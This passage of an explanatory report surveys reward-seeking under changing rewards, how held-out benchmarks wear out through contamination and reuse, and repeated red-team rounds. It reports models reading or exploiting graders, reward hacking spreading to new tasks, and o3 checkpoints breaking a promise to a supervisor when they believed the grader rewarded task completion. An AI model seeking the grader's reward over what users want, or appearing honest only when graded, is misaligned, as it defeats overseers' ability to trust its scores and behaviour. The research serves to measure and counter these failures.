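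How easily a policy can identify which version of the reward is in use depends on the task. In ordinary RLHF, the prompt does not reveal the reward model. Randomly dropping rubric criteria also hides the version, because the selection changes at every step. Coding tasks are riskier, since the tests or even the grading program may be in files that the model can open. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that checkpoints from the training of OpenAI's o3 looked for or read the grader in up to a third of attempts on some evaluations. In another example from the paper, a prompt asked for an odd number but contained stray data about a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

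A policy that can't tell which version of the reward is in use may still adapt to each one as training updates its parameters. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds*, an essay on changing training objectives, calls this "strategy churn" and predicts it when the objectives require different behaviour and the model can't tell them apart. When the same behaviour serves all the objectives, the essay predicts a single general strategy instead. In the comments, a researcher describes an experiment in which small models had to infer a mathematical rule from examples while the set of rules gradually changed. The slower the change, the more often a model relearned the latest set instead of finding a method that worked for all of them. By analogy, refreshing rewards more often would favour a general strategy over a series of narrow exploits. That strategy could be reward-seeking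 or the intended behaviour.

### The case that variety favours the intended behaviour

Doing what the user wants also scores well under every sound version of a reward, and it doesn't require the model to learn anything about the grader. If the versions have different flaws and the policy can't identify them, the intended behaviour may be the only strategy that is never penalized. Refreshing the reward would then work as its proponents hope. A strategy that works across tasks also need not involve reward-seeking. A commenter on *Physics of RL* gives the example of arithmetic, which probably generalizes well.

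There is some evidence that good traits can spread in this way. OpenAI rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations, and the models' behaviour improved on many separate tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results with an open model, GPT-OSS-20B. After 100 training steps, the model did better in subject areas left out of training and was less likely to behave badly when asked to play a hostile character. The effect was much weaker in other models. Samyani and Jozdien attribute this to training data quality and to newer models having less room to improve. However, a reward-seeker that recognized these tests could also have scored well on them.

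Developers may also be able to reduce reward-seeking's advantage in training through inoculation prompting, which means explicitly asking for the exploit, for example by telling the model to write code that passes only the given tests. Exploiting the tests then counts as following instructions, so training is less likely to teach the model that reward and instructions conflict. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that this could let models with well-behaved motivations score nearly as well as reward-seeking ones. It also argues that reward-seeking is only one of several simple motivations that reinforcement learning could favour.

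Højmark and colleagues are more pessimistic. The usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong goal is to train it on situations where the wrong goal and the right one lead to different actions. But a competent reward-seeker also predicts what the grader will reward in those situations, so it gets a high score and leaves no errors for training to correct.

### Measuring reward-seeking in o3

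Since the two kinds of model behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the user wants, Højmark and colleagues created a conflict. They changed what a model believed about its grader and measured how its behaviour changed:

1. They wrote thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewards one style of code and users prefer the opposite style. In the other set, the preferences are swapped.
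2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set. The documents described what each party preferred, not how AI models behaved, so that the copies couldn't simply imitate an example.
3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and counted how often each used the style in question.

The difference between the two rates is the "grader gap". If one copy uses a style 80% of the time when the grader supposedly prefers it, and the other uses it 30% of the time when users supposedly prefer it, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. Giving the parties opposite preferences matters because in early trials a model told about one party's preference often responded as if the others shared it.

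To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model had learned to please.

They then applied it to several versions of o3 saved during one reinforcement learning run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's average lead over other parties tended to grow during the run, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the model was not simply becoming more obedient in general.

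A second test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could then complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader supposedly rewards completing the task | Grader supposedly rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

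Before the fine-tuning, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed the grader rewarded task completion. The rate changed much more when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who saw only the 9% figure might conclude that the model was honest.

These results show that reward-seeking can grow during training, but not that changing the reward caused it. The late version had more training, which could have strengthened reward-seeking even with a fixed reward, or made the model better at recognizing when it was being graded. The trend may not be general either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after training on automatically checked tasks.

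### Does reward hacking carry over to new tasks?

For the objection to hold, what a model learns from one flawed reward must also affect its behaviour elsewhere. Models can at least learn the individual exploits. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models trained in four deliberately flawed environments often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to. One environment let the model tamper with its reward, and another let it evaluate itself.

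Højmark and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by MacDiarmid and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, in which training on open reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of Højmark and colleagues' own research, adds more direct evidence by applying their method to two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. The average grader gap was 86 points for the model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original model. The test concerned a harmless choice between two ways of building a list in Python, so the model had learned more than a set of tricks for passing tests. The gap grew far less in the other model, based on Kimi K2.5, which Redwood also judged to have adopted hacking less thoroughly.

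The goals a model carries into new situations may depend on which features stand out during training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on one or more tasks in sequence, using over 100 training pipelines, and observed them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Salient features drove how the agents generalized. If the same holds for language models, a grading file that the model can easily find might encourage reward-seeking more than a hidden reward model would, even if both changed equally often.

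### An experiment to separate the two accounts

A direct test would be to train copies of one model on the same tasks with the same compute, changing only how often the reward switches between versions. With ten versions and 1,000 training steps, for example, one copy could spend 100 steps on each version before moving to the next. Another could switch every 10 steps and go through the whole set ten times. Both would see every version equally often, so the number of versions could not explain a difference between them. A third copy, trained on only one version, would show the effect of having any variety.

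The researchers would repeat these runs with versions that share a flaw, versions with different flaws and versions with no known flaw. A label in the prompt would identify the current version in half the runs. They would then measure each copy's grader gap on style choices that no version had rewarded, and subtract the starting model's gap.

If changing rewards does teach a model to pursue whatever is rewarded, faster switching should widen the grader gap, mainly when the flaws differ and the label is present. If variety instead favours the intended behaviour, the gap should stay the same or shrink. An independent judge would also have to count ordinary exploits, because faster switching could reduce them while widening the gap.

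A short experiment might miss reward-seeking that starts out very rare. *Physics of RL* proposes fine-tuning the model beforehand so that it reasons about reward more often. The experiment would then show whether refreshing rewards strengthens existing reward-seeking, but not how often reward-seeking would appear without the fine-tuning.

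## How long does a held-out evaluation stay useful, and what does replacing it cost?

A held-out evaluation is a test whose questions are kept out of training, and it has no fixed lifetime. Reusing a test many times has usually done less harm than it could in theory. Leaked questions, faulty questions and rising scores do more harm, and together they led OpenAI to drop one of the best-known coding tests after 18 months. Replacing the questions removes the leaked ones, but new scores are then hard to compare with old ones unless the two versions share some questions or some of the same models were tested on both.

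### Three ways a test wears out

A test's questions or answers can enter a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. The model may then reproduce answers that it could not have worked out. Contamination is often accidental, because developers train on web text and many test designers publish their questions online.

A test also becomes less useful when developers choose models by their scores on it. This happens even if no question leaks, because the top-scoring version's lead is partly due to luck, as with gold scores.

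Finally, models can score so high on a test that it no longer separates good models from better ones. Tests have been reaching this point sooner. Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues (2022) noted in *Dynatask* that older tests such as ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, took several years to get there, while the language tests SQuAD and GLUE took about one year.

Rotating in new questions deals with contamination and selection, because luck on the old questions doesn't carry over to the new ones. It doesn't help when models score near the ceiling, since the new questions are just as easy. Raising the ceiling takes harder questions, such as ones that people write to defeat current models, and scores on a harder test can't be compared directly with the old scores.

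How soon an evaluation needs replacing also depends on what is making it less useful. Overfitting from repeated selection depends on how often the evaluation is used rather than on its age. Contamination depends on how long the questions have been public and when each model's training data ends. How soon scores reach the ceiling depends on how fast models improve.

### Why reuse is safe for models fixed in advance

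Suppose that a developer has 100 finished models and scores them all on the same 1,000 questions. Each score differs by chance from the model's true accuracy, which is the share of all such questions that it would get right. For one model and n questions, Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of a difference larger than ε is at most 2 × exp(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of k models is off by that much is at most k times as large, a step known as the union bound:

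chance of any error above ε ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

With k = 100 and n = 1,000, the right-hand side falls to 5% at ε = 0.064, so the developer can be 95% confident that all 100 scores are within 6.4 points of the truth. The margin is 4.3 points for a single model and 8.0 for 10,000 models. Because it grows so slowly, a test could last almost indefinitely if developers fixed all their models in advance.

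In practice, developers look at one model's score before they build the next. Blum and Hardt (2015) explain in *The Ladder* why the guarantee then fails. The second model depends on the first score, which depends on the questions, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it directly. The union bound has to cover every model the developer might have built in response to any possible sequence of scores. A score on 1,000 questions can take 1,001 values, so after ten scores there are about 10^30 possible next models, and the margin widens to 19 points. After 100 scores it is 59 points, which guarantees almost nothing.

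That is a worst case, but Blum and Hardt also describe a simple attack that produces large errors. For a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, it could go like this:

1. Submit 1,000 answer sheets filled in at random.
2. Keep the ones that score 50% or more.
3. On each question, give the answer that most of the kept sheets gave, and submit the result.

A kept sheet is right on about 51.2% of the questions by luck, and the majority vote of some 500 such sheets is right on about 71%. On new questions, the majority vote would still score 50%. The bound holds for the 1,000 random sheets, whose scores should all be within 7.3 points of 50%. Only the majority vote was built from earlier scores, and its score is 21 points too high.

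Developers can cause similar damage without meaning to. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. Following a common procedure, they picked the features that correlated with the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier. With 500 features, it scored over 63% on the held-out examples.

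### Making a test last by releasing less information

Each score reveals a little about the questions, so a test can last longer if its owner reveals less. Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout that limits what the developer sees of the held-out data. It compares each model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, and the developer learns only that they are close. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out score with some random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget is used up, the owner has to replace the data.

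The number of models that Thresholdout can check grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of mismatches stays below roughly the square of that size. How long the set stays useful therefore depends on how often developers overfit, and those who rarely do can use it for a very long time. In the experiment with random labels, the algorithm prevented the false gain, but reported scores could be wrong by up to 4 points, the threshold that the researchers had chosen.

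Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder method for leaderboards. It reports a new score only if the submission beats the developer's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of one point, the reported score can change only about 100 times, however many models the developer submits, so the union bound covers far fewer possible histories. In the worst case, an ordinary leaderboard's error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, while the Ladder's grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of that number.

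They tested a version of the Ladder that sets its margin automatically, at about one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. With 4,000 hidden labels, an attack like the one above badly biased an ordinary leaderboard but only slightly biased the Ladder. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle machine learning competition. The Ladder's rankings were nearly the same as the originals, so honest competitors would have lost little.

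*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder has a vulnerability that leads to severe overfitting on small tests. Both methods also require the test's owner to control every score that developers see. When the questions and answers are public, as in many language-model benchmarks, developers can calculate exact scores themselves.

### Reuse did less harm than feared

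The first large checks of old tests found little damage from reuse. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test by following the original procedure, with photographs from the same website and period and the same instructions for labellers. A decade's worth of image classifiers scored 11 to 14 points lower in accuracy on the new test than on the original, a drop equivalent to about five years of progress.

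The best model lost 10.7 points on the new test, going from 82.9% to 72.2%, while AlexNet, a much older model, lost 12.5. This is evidence against reuse as the cause of the drop, because reuse should have hurt the newest models most, as their developers had had the longest time to tune them to the old test. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each extra point on the old test went with an average of 1.1 extra points on the new one. On a second image test, CIFAR-10, the figure was 1.7.

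Recht and colleagues conclude that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they built a test from only the easiest candidates, models scored almost the same as on the original. This suggests that reusing the original test had done little harm, but also that replacing a test is risky, because even a careful copy can differ in difficulty from the original by more than the progress it is supposed to measure.

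Kaggle competitions avoid this problem because the organizers usually split one set of examples at random into a public part and a private part. Competitors see their public scores throughout, and the private scores decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores across 120 competitions and found little sign of overfitting. Even among the best submissions, any effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had very small test sets or splits that were not random. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), which covers 15 years of the platform, also found that public and private scores generally move in parallel.

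One explanation is that developers behave as if they were using the Ladder. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes a "leaderboard principle", by which researchers care only whether a model improves on the previous best. If they ignore small differences, most scores don't influence what they do next. But the evidence from Kaggle may not apply fully to the largest AI companies, since Kaggle limits how often people can submit.

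### Leaked questions are a bigger problem

Language models train on much of the public web, so their developers can contaminate a test without looking at a score. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* by writing a new version of GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems from 2021. They did not publish the questions in the new version, GSM1k.

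To match the difficulty of the original test, annotators wrote 2,108 problems with the same spread of solution lengths, which review and a final selection reduced to 1,205. When other annotators saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new test was if anything slightly easier.

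Some models scored up to 8% worse on GSM1k, a new test written to match GSM8k, than on GSM8k itself. The Phi and Mistral families showed a drop at almost every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to have larger drops, which suggests partial memorization. The relationship was moderate (squared rank correlation of 0.36), so memorization of the exact questions is probably not the whole explanation.

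The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues think these models may also have seen the questions but could solve new ones anyway. They note that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the training data for that model alone. A contaminated test can therefore be roughly accurate for a model that has mastered the subject but overrate weaker ones.

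### When the questions are new every day

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, should be hard to overfit because it has no fixed questions. Users write their own prompts, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena ranks the models with the formula that reward models usually use to compare pairs of responses.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that selection could still distort the rankings, because companies could test several versions privately and publish only one. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

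To see how much scores vary by chance, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the error margins, of about 20 points each, overlap. They do, but with noise of that size, publishing only the better of two identical entries raises the score by about 6 points on average.

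The size of the advantage in practice is disputed. A simulation by Singh and colleagues suggested large gains, but LMArena points out that the result depends on how much they assumed the versions would vary. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. Both sides have an interest in the result, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on it.

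LMArena also argues that the bias fades as new votes come in, because the selection used only the old ones. This is rotation, and it should work if the new votes eventually outweigh the old. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model tested before release has a preliminary score until it receives enough votes after release.

New votes don't remove the advantage of training on the kind of prompts that Arena's users write. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. They also trained three copies of a model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate against a standard opponent from 23.5% to 49.9% on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts taken from the platform. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from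 66.5% to 65.9%.

LMArena replies that Arena-Hard is not the leaderboard and uses an AI judge, so the gain on the leaderboard could be smaller. The result still shows that rotation doesn't stop a model from specializing in one type of question.

### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

All three kinds of wear can affect a test at once, which makes a rising score hard to interpret. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a problem description and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier version, with three engineers checking each problem.

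In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many of the problems models still failed were faulty. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model often failed. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole test. Some tests required a particular function name that wasn't in the problem description, and others checked for features the description didn't ask for. If no model could solve the faulty problems fairly, the real maximum score would be about 84%.

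The other reason was contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem, and a judge checked that GPT-5 was not revealing the answers. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the description for at least some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description left out. The parameter apparently came from the project's release notes.

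This is strong evidence of contamination, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points it added to any model's score. Selection may also have raised scores, since companies reported them with each major release, but the audit did not examine selection. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs its own evaluations, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a similar test with longer tasks, as a replacement, but retracted that advice four and a half months later, on 8 July 2026 (date from The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). In its announcement, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Scores on the public part had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

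Others had found problems too. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* checked the full set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

The replacement evaluation had the same weakness as the old one because its tasks came from the same kind of source. Programmers write tests to check one particular change, and those tests often reject other correct solutions. New tasks of this kind are less likely to be in the training data, but their tests are just as likely to reject correct solutions.

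### Tests renewed on a schedule

Some developers replace questions regularly, before anyone shows that they have leaked. White, Dooley and colleagues introduced LiveBench in 2024, with questions taken from recent sources such as mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles. They planned to update it monthly and replace all the questions about every six months.

LiveCodeBench, which Jain, Han and colleagues introduced the same year, collects problems from programming contests and keeps the old ones, each with its publication date. Anyone can score a model on only the problems newer than its training data. The dates can also reveal contamination. DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on problems that LeetCode published from September 2023 onward than on its earlier ones. Their scores on problems from other contest sites changed much less over time, so a general weakness on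 recent problems is an unlikely explanation.

SWE-rebench, from Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), applies the same idea to software projects. An automated pipeline collects recent problems, and the leaderboard adds new ones roughly every month. The leaderboard also marks results as possibly contaminated when the model is newer than the problems. The developers compared its scores with those on the older SWE-bench Verified and concluded that contamination may have inflated some models' results on the older test. As with ImageNet, though, lower scores on new problems could also mean that the problems are harder.

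Frequent renewal leaves less time to check new problems. Three engineers reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified and still missed some faults, and a pipeline that adds problems every month can't rely on that much human work. Small batches also give noisy scores. If a model's true accuracy is 60%, its score on 50 new problems could be from about 46% to 74% by chance.

### Comparing scores across versions

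Replacing the questions adds noise, even with large tests. Suppose a model with a true accuracy of 60% takes two independent versions of a test, each with 500 questions of the same average difficulty. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or 2.2 points, for each score and 3.1 points for the difference between them, so the scores can differ by about 6 points by chance. Reducing that to 2 points would require about 4,600 questions in each version.

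Replacing a fifth of the questions at a time, rather than all of them, more than halves the noise at each change. If 400 of the 500 stay the same, and the model gives the same answers to them both times, only the 100 replaced questions can change its score, so chance differences rarely exceed 2.7 points. However, a leaked question may stay in use for several rounds.

Questions that appear in both versions also help correct for a difference in difficulty, an adjustment examination boards call equating. Suppose last year's models averaged 55% on the old version and 56% on the shared questions, while this year's averaged 60% on the new version and 66% on the shared questions. This year's models did 10 points better on the same questions, so they should have scored about 65% on the new version if it were as hard as the old one. The new version is therefore about 5 points harder, and adding 5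 points to its scores makes them comparable with the old ones.

Equating works only if the common questions have not leaked. Suppose 4 of the 10 points came from memorized answers. The real improvement would then be 6 points and the right correction 1 point, so equating would give every model on the new version 4 points too many. The common questions are also the oldest in use, so they are the most likely to have leaked.

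Developers of AI tests have an option that examination boards lack, which is to give the new test to the old candidates. Recht and colleagues did this with ImageNet, and a straight line fitted the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A model with 75% on the old test should get about 63% on the new one. The slope also shows that stronger models lost less, so adding a fixed number of points would not have been enough. This method requires the old models to still be available, and contamination of the old test would distort the line.

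### Putting different tests on one scale

Item response models extend equating to many questions and many models at once. In a common version, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here a measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a right answer is 50%. With a = 1, it is 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and 95% when it is three units above. A computer estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the right and wrong answers. Two models can then be compared even if they answered mostly different questions, as long as other questions or models link them.

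The formula also shows why a test is of little use when scores are near the maximum. The information an answer provides about ability is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. At p = 95%, this is about a fifth of its value at 50%, so a test would need about five times as many questions to measure ability as precisely.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, uses the same curve for whole benchmarks. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, each AI model has a capability, and the curve predicts the model's score. If one model has scores on benchmarks A and B, and another has scores on B and C, then B puts all three benchmarks on one scale. A benchmark can be retired once models reach its maximum score, while newer ones continue the scale. Only differences between capabilities matter in the formula, so Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5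 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

An index like this can keep scores comparable over a long period, but it assumes that a single number describes each model. A model that is unusually good at coding will look stronger if most of its recent benchmarks involve coding. Contamination of one benchmark also raises the estimate, though less when the model has scores on many others.

Arena's rankings depend on the same kind of links, since two models that have never been paired can be compared through shared opponents. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons. They simulated four models whose strengths differed between two kinds of task. When one model was retired halfway through, as the mix of tasks changed, the final ranking of the others was wrong. Replacing the questions while retiring old models removes the evidence needed to compare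 results from before and after the change.

### Keeping the questions private

A private test needs replacing less often, because developers can't train on questions they have never seen. Its questions also stay in use, so scores remain comparable. OpenAI now favours this approach and cites GDPval, for which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers, but it acknowledges that the process takes a lot of resources.

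Even private test questions become less useful when their scores are used to select systems. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the organizers of the ARC Prize, a visual puzzle competition, who recognized this risk in their own test. By 2024, they had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. With so few tasks, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound would allow errors of up to 25 points in those scores, even if competitors had fixed all their systems before seeing any results.

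The questions can also leak during testing, because an evaluator usually has to send them to a company's servers to test its model. Zhang and colleagues did this with GSM1k, trusting that companies don't normally train on such data. They also kept back a few extra problems that had passed every check, so that they could later test whether the others had leaked.

Keeping a test private also makes its faults harder to find. Outsiders could check SWE-Bench Pro because many of its tasks were public, but they have to trust the owner of a fully private test. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines such risks. It counts an evaluator as private if any part of its process is hidden, which includes Arena as well as companies such as Scale AI, the developer of GSM1k and SWE-Bench Pro.

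A compromise is to keep a test private for a limited time. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k in June 2025, or earlier if three open models from different families reached 95% on it. Outsiders could then check the questions once they were no longer needed for measuring progress. To decide when to replace a test, its owner could also compare scores on the main questions with scores on a small reserve of questions. The owner would need to use the reserve sparingly, because it too becomes less reliable if developers learn the results, as does a gold score used to decide when to update a reward.

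## Do repeated red-team rounds and new red teams make models harder to exploit?

Repeated red-team rounds make models harder to exploit, including with some attacks not used in training, but many attacks still work afterwards. It is much less clear whether a new red team finds more than the previous team would in another round, because hardly anyone has measured this.

A red team is a group of people, or a program, that tries to make a model misbehave so that its developers can correct the faults. In a repeated round, the team attacks the model again after the developers have retrained it on the team's earlier findings. Developers often retrain the model and bring in a new team at the same time, and then they can't tell whether new findings come from the new team or from changes in the model.

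### What repeated rounds can achieve in theory

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, analyse a simplified version of this cycle. A classifier, such as a program that labels requests as harmful or harmless, goes through these steps:

1. Developers fit the classifier to a mixture of cases. It gets at most a fraction e of that mixture wrong.
2. Annotators find the cases that the classifier gets wrong.
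3. Those errors join the mixture, with the same weight as the original cases and as the errors from each earlier round.
4. Developers fit a new classifier to the new mixture, and the cycle repeats.

At the end, all the classifiers vote on each case. If developers could fit every mixture perfectly, three rounds would remove all error. Each classifier would correctly classify the cases its predecessors got wrong, so no two would be wrong on the same case.

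With imperfect fitting, three rounds reduce the error from order e to order e², provided that the original cases are close to the ones that matter. For e = 5%, e² is 0.25%. This ignores constant factors, which a short calculation can supply:

- The first classifier is wrong on up to 5% of ordinary cases.
- The second trains on a mixture in which half the cases are ordinary and half are the first one's errors. Its own errors could all fall in one half, where they would make up 10%. It therefore repeats at most a tenth of the first classifier's mistakes, or 0.5% of all cases.
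- The third trains on three equal parts and could be wrong on up to 15% of any one of them. It shares at most 0.75% of all cases with the first classifier. It shares at most 1.5% with the second, which may itself be wrong on 10% of ordinary cases.

The vote fails only where at least two classifiers are wrong, so its error rate is at most the sum of these figures, 2.75%. They can't all be at their maximum together, and a tighter count lowers the limit to 1.5%. That is an improvement on 5% but still far above 0.25%. The gain is proportionally larger for a better classifier. With e = 1%, the simple sum is 0.11%.

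The same arithmetic shows why further rounds may not help. By the 20th round the mixture has 20 equal parts, so a classifier could get one whole part wrong, such as everything annotators found in round three, and still have an overall error of only 5%. Shirali and colleagues prove that, however many rounds developers run and however they weight the mixture and the votes, the error can remain at e²/8 or more (about 0.03% for e = 5%).

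This is a worst case, and a lucky sequence of classifiers could do better. Shirali and colleagues simulated the cycle 100 times on a set of labelled photographs and 50 times on a set of sentence pairs to see how often the problem arises. They kept only examples that an existing model had classified correctly, so a perfect solution was available. The cycle failed to reach it in either case. On the photographs, sequences that were doing badly tended to keep doing badly, even with extra rounds. So even if repeated retraining converges, errors can remain.

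A nested design reduces the error to order e³, or 0.0125% for e = 5%, again ignoring constants. Developers treat a whole three-round cycle as a single step, collect the errors of its majority vote, add them to the mixture and run another cycle. After three cycles, they take a vote of the three votes. The nine rounds of annotation have to happen in sequence because each cycle needs the errors of the one before. Nine rounds in a simple chain would guarantee only order e². Shirali and colleagues prove that the error of the nested design can remain at e³/2, so the second layer isn't guaranteed to square the error again, to e⁴.

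### When annotators disagree

These results assume that every case has a correct label. Annotators often disagree about whether a response is harmful, and Shirali and colleagues show that repeated rounds then concentrate on the disputed cases. If more than a fraction e of cases have random labels, those cases can soon make up a substantial part of the mixture.

Suppose 10% of cases are so ambiguous that their labels amount to a coin toss, and a classifier gets 1% of the others wrong. It will seem wrong on half of the ambiguous cases, or 5% of the total, compared with 0.9% for its real errors. About 85% of the "failures" collected for the next round would then be disagreements about labels. Training on them teaches the model nothing useful and leaves less room for ordinary cases. A red team rewarded for the number of failures it reports would have an incentive to look for these ambiguous cases.

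Red teaming also differs from the theory in ways that make its results worse than the theory predicts. The theory assumes that annotators find every type of error in each round, while a real team finds only a small sample. Developers usually release the latest model rather than a vote of every version, so the guarantee doesn't cover that model. An error rate of 1.5% is an average over a fixed set of cases, but someone who wants to misuse a model doesn't choose cases at random and may need only one of the remaining failures.

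### Twenty rounds with human attackers

The longest experiment of this kind took place before chatbots were in wide use. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, asked crowd workers to write sentences about ten short passages. A model had to decide whether each sentence followed from its passage. There were 20 rounds, each taking about a day, and three separate groups of workers:

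- One group wrote sentences without seeing a model.
- Another earned a bonus for each sentence that fooled a model, which stayed the same throughout.
- The third earned the same bonus, but the researchers retrained the model on that group's sentences after every round.

The researchers then trained a model on each group's sentences and tested it on about 1,000 questions that experts had written without trying to fool any model. Training on the third group's data gave the highest accuracy, 84.4%. That was 26% fewer errors than with the first group's data, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for the first group. The third group's data also did significantly better than the second group's. The second and third groups were both trying to fool a model, so this is good evidence that updating the model between rounds improves the data more than adversarial effort alone.

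The gain took time to appear, and in the first four rounds ordinary sentences gave the most accurate model. In the theory, most of the guaranteed benefit comes in the first three rounds, but a developer who stopped then would have concluded that adversarial data was harmful. The result doesn't contradict the theory, which assumes that annotators uncover all the errors in a single round. In the experiment they wrote 550 sentences a round, so one round in the theory could correspond to many in the experiment. The model's remaining error of 15.6% was also far above any theoretical minimum. The researchers stopped after 20 rounds because accuracy was levelling off, but the experiment can't show whether forgetting caused this.

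The results fit the prediction about disputed labels better. Other workers checked every sentence, and the researchers dropped those without clear agreement on the label, which were 37% of the third group's sentences and 30% of the first group's. This checking is one reason the adversarial sentences took longer to produce and cost about twice as much each.

Wallace and colleagues also tested the three final models on two other datasets that did not use the ten passages, and all three did about as well as the model they had started from. Twenty rounds had therefore made the model more reliable on new questions about the ten passages, but not measurably better elsewhere. This suggests that red teaming can make a model robust in the areas a team keeps attacking while leaving it as weak as before in the areas the team ignores.

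### Training the attacker and the defender together

Replacing the human attackers with a model allows a new round at every training step. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a single language model play both sides. It first rewrites a request so that the defender is more likely to handle it wrongly, then answers that request as the defender. A separate judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused.

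Half of the original requests are harmless. The attacker wins on these by provoking a refusal, so the defender can't succeed by refusing everything. Training rewards each side for the other's failures and updates both together.

The paper gives a theoretical reason to expect this training to make the defender safe. Suppose training reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its strategy. The defender can always refuse, and the proof assumes a refusal scores zero. If some request led to an answer with a negative score, the defender could do better by refusing it, so no such request exists at equilibrium. But "safe" here means safe according to the judge, so a mistake in the judge would survive even at equilibrium. Real training also stops well short of equilibrium.

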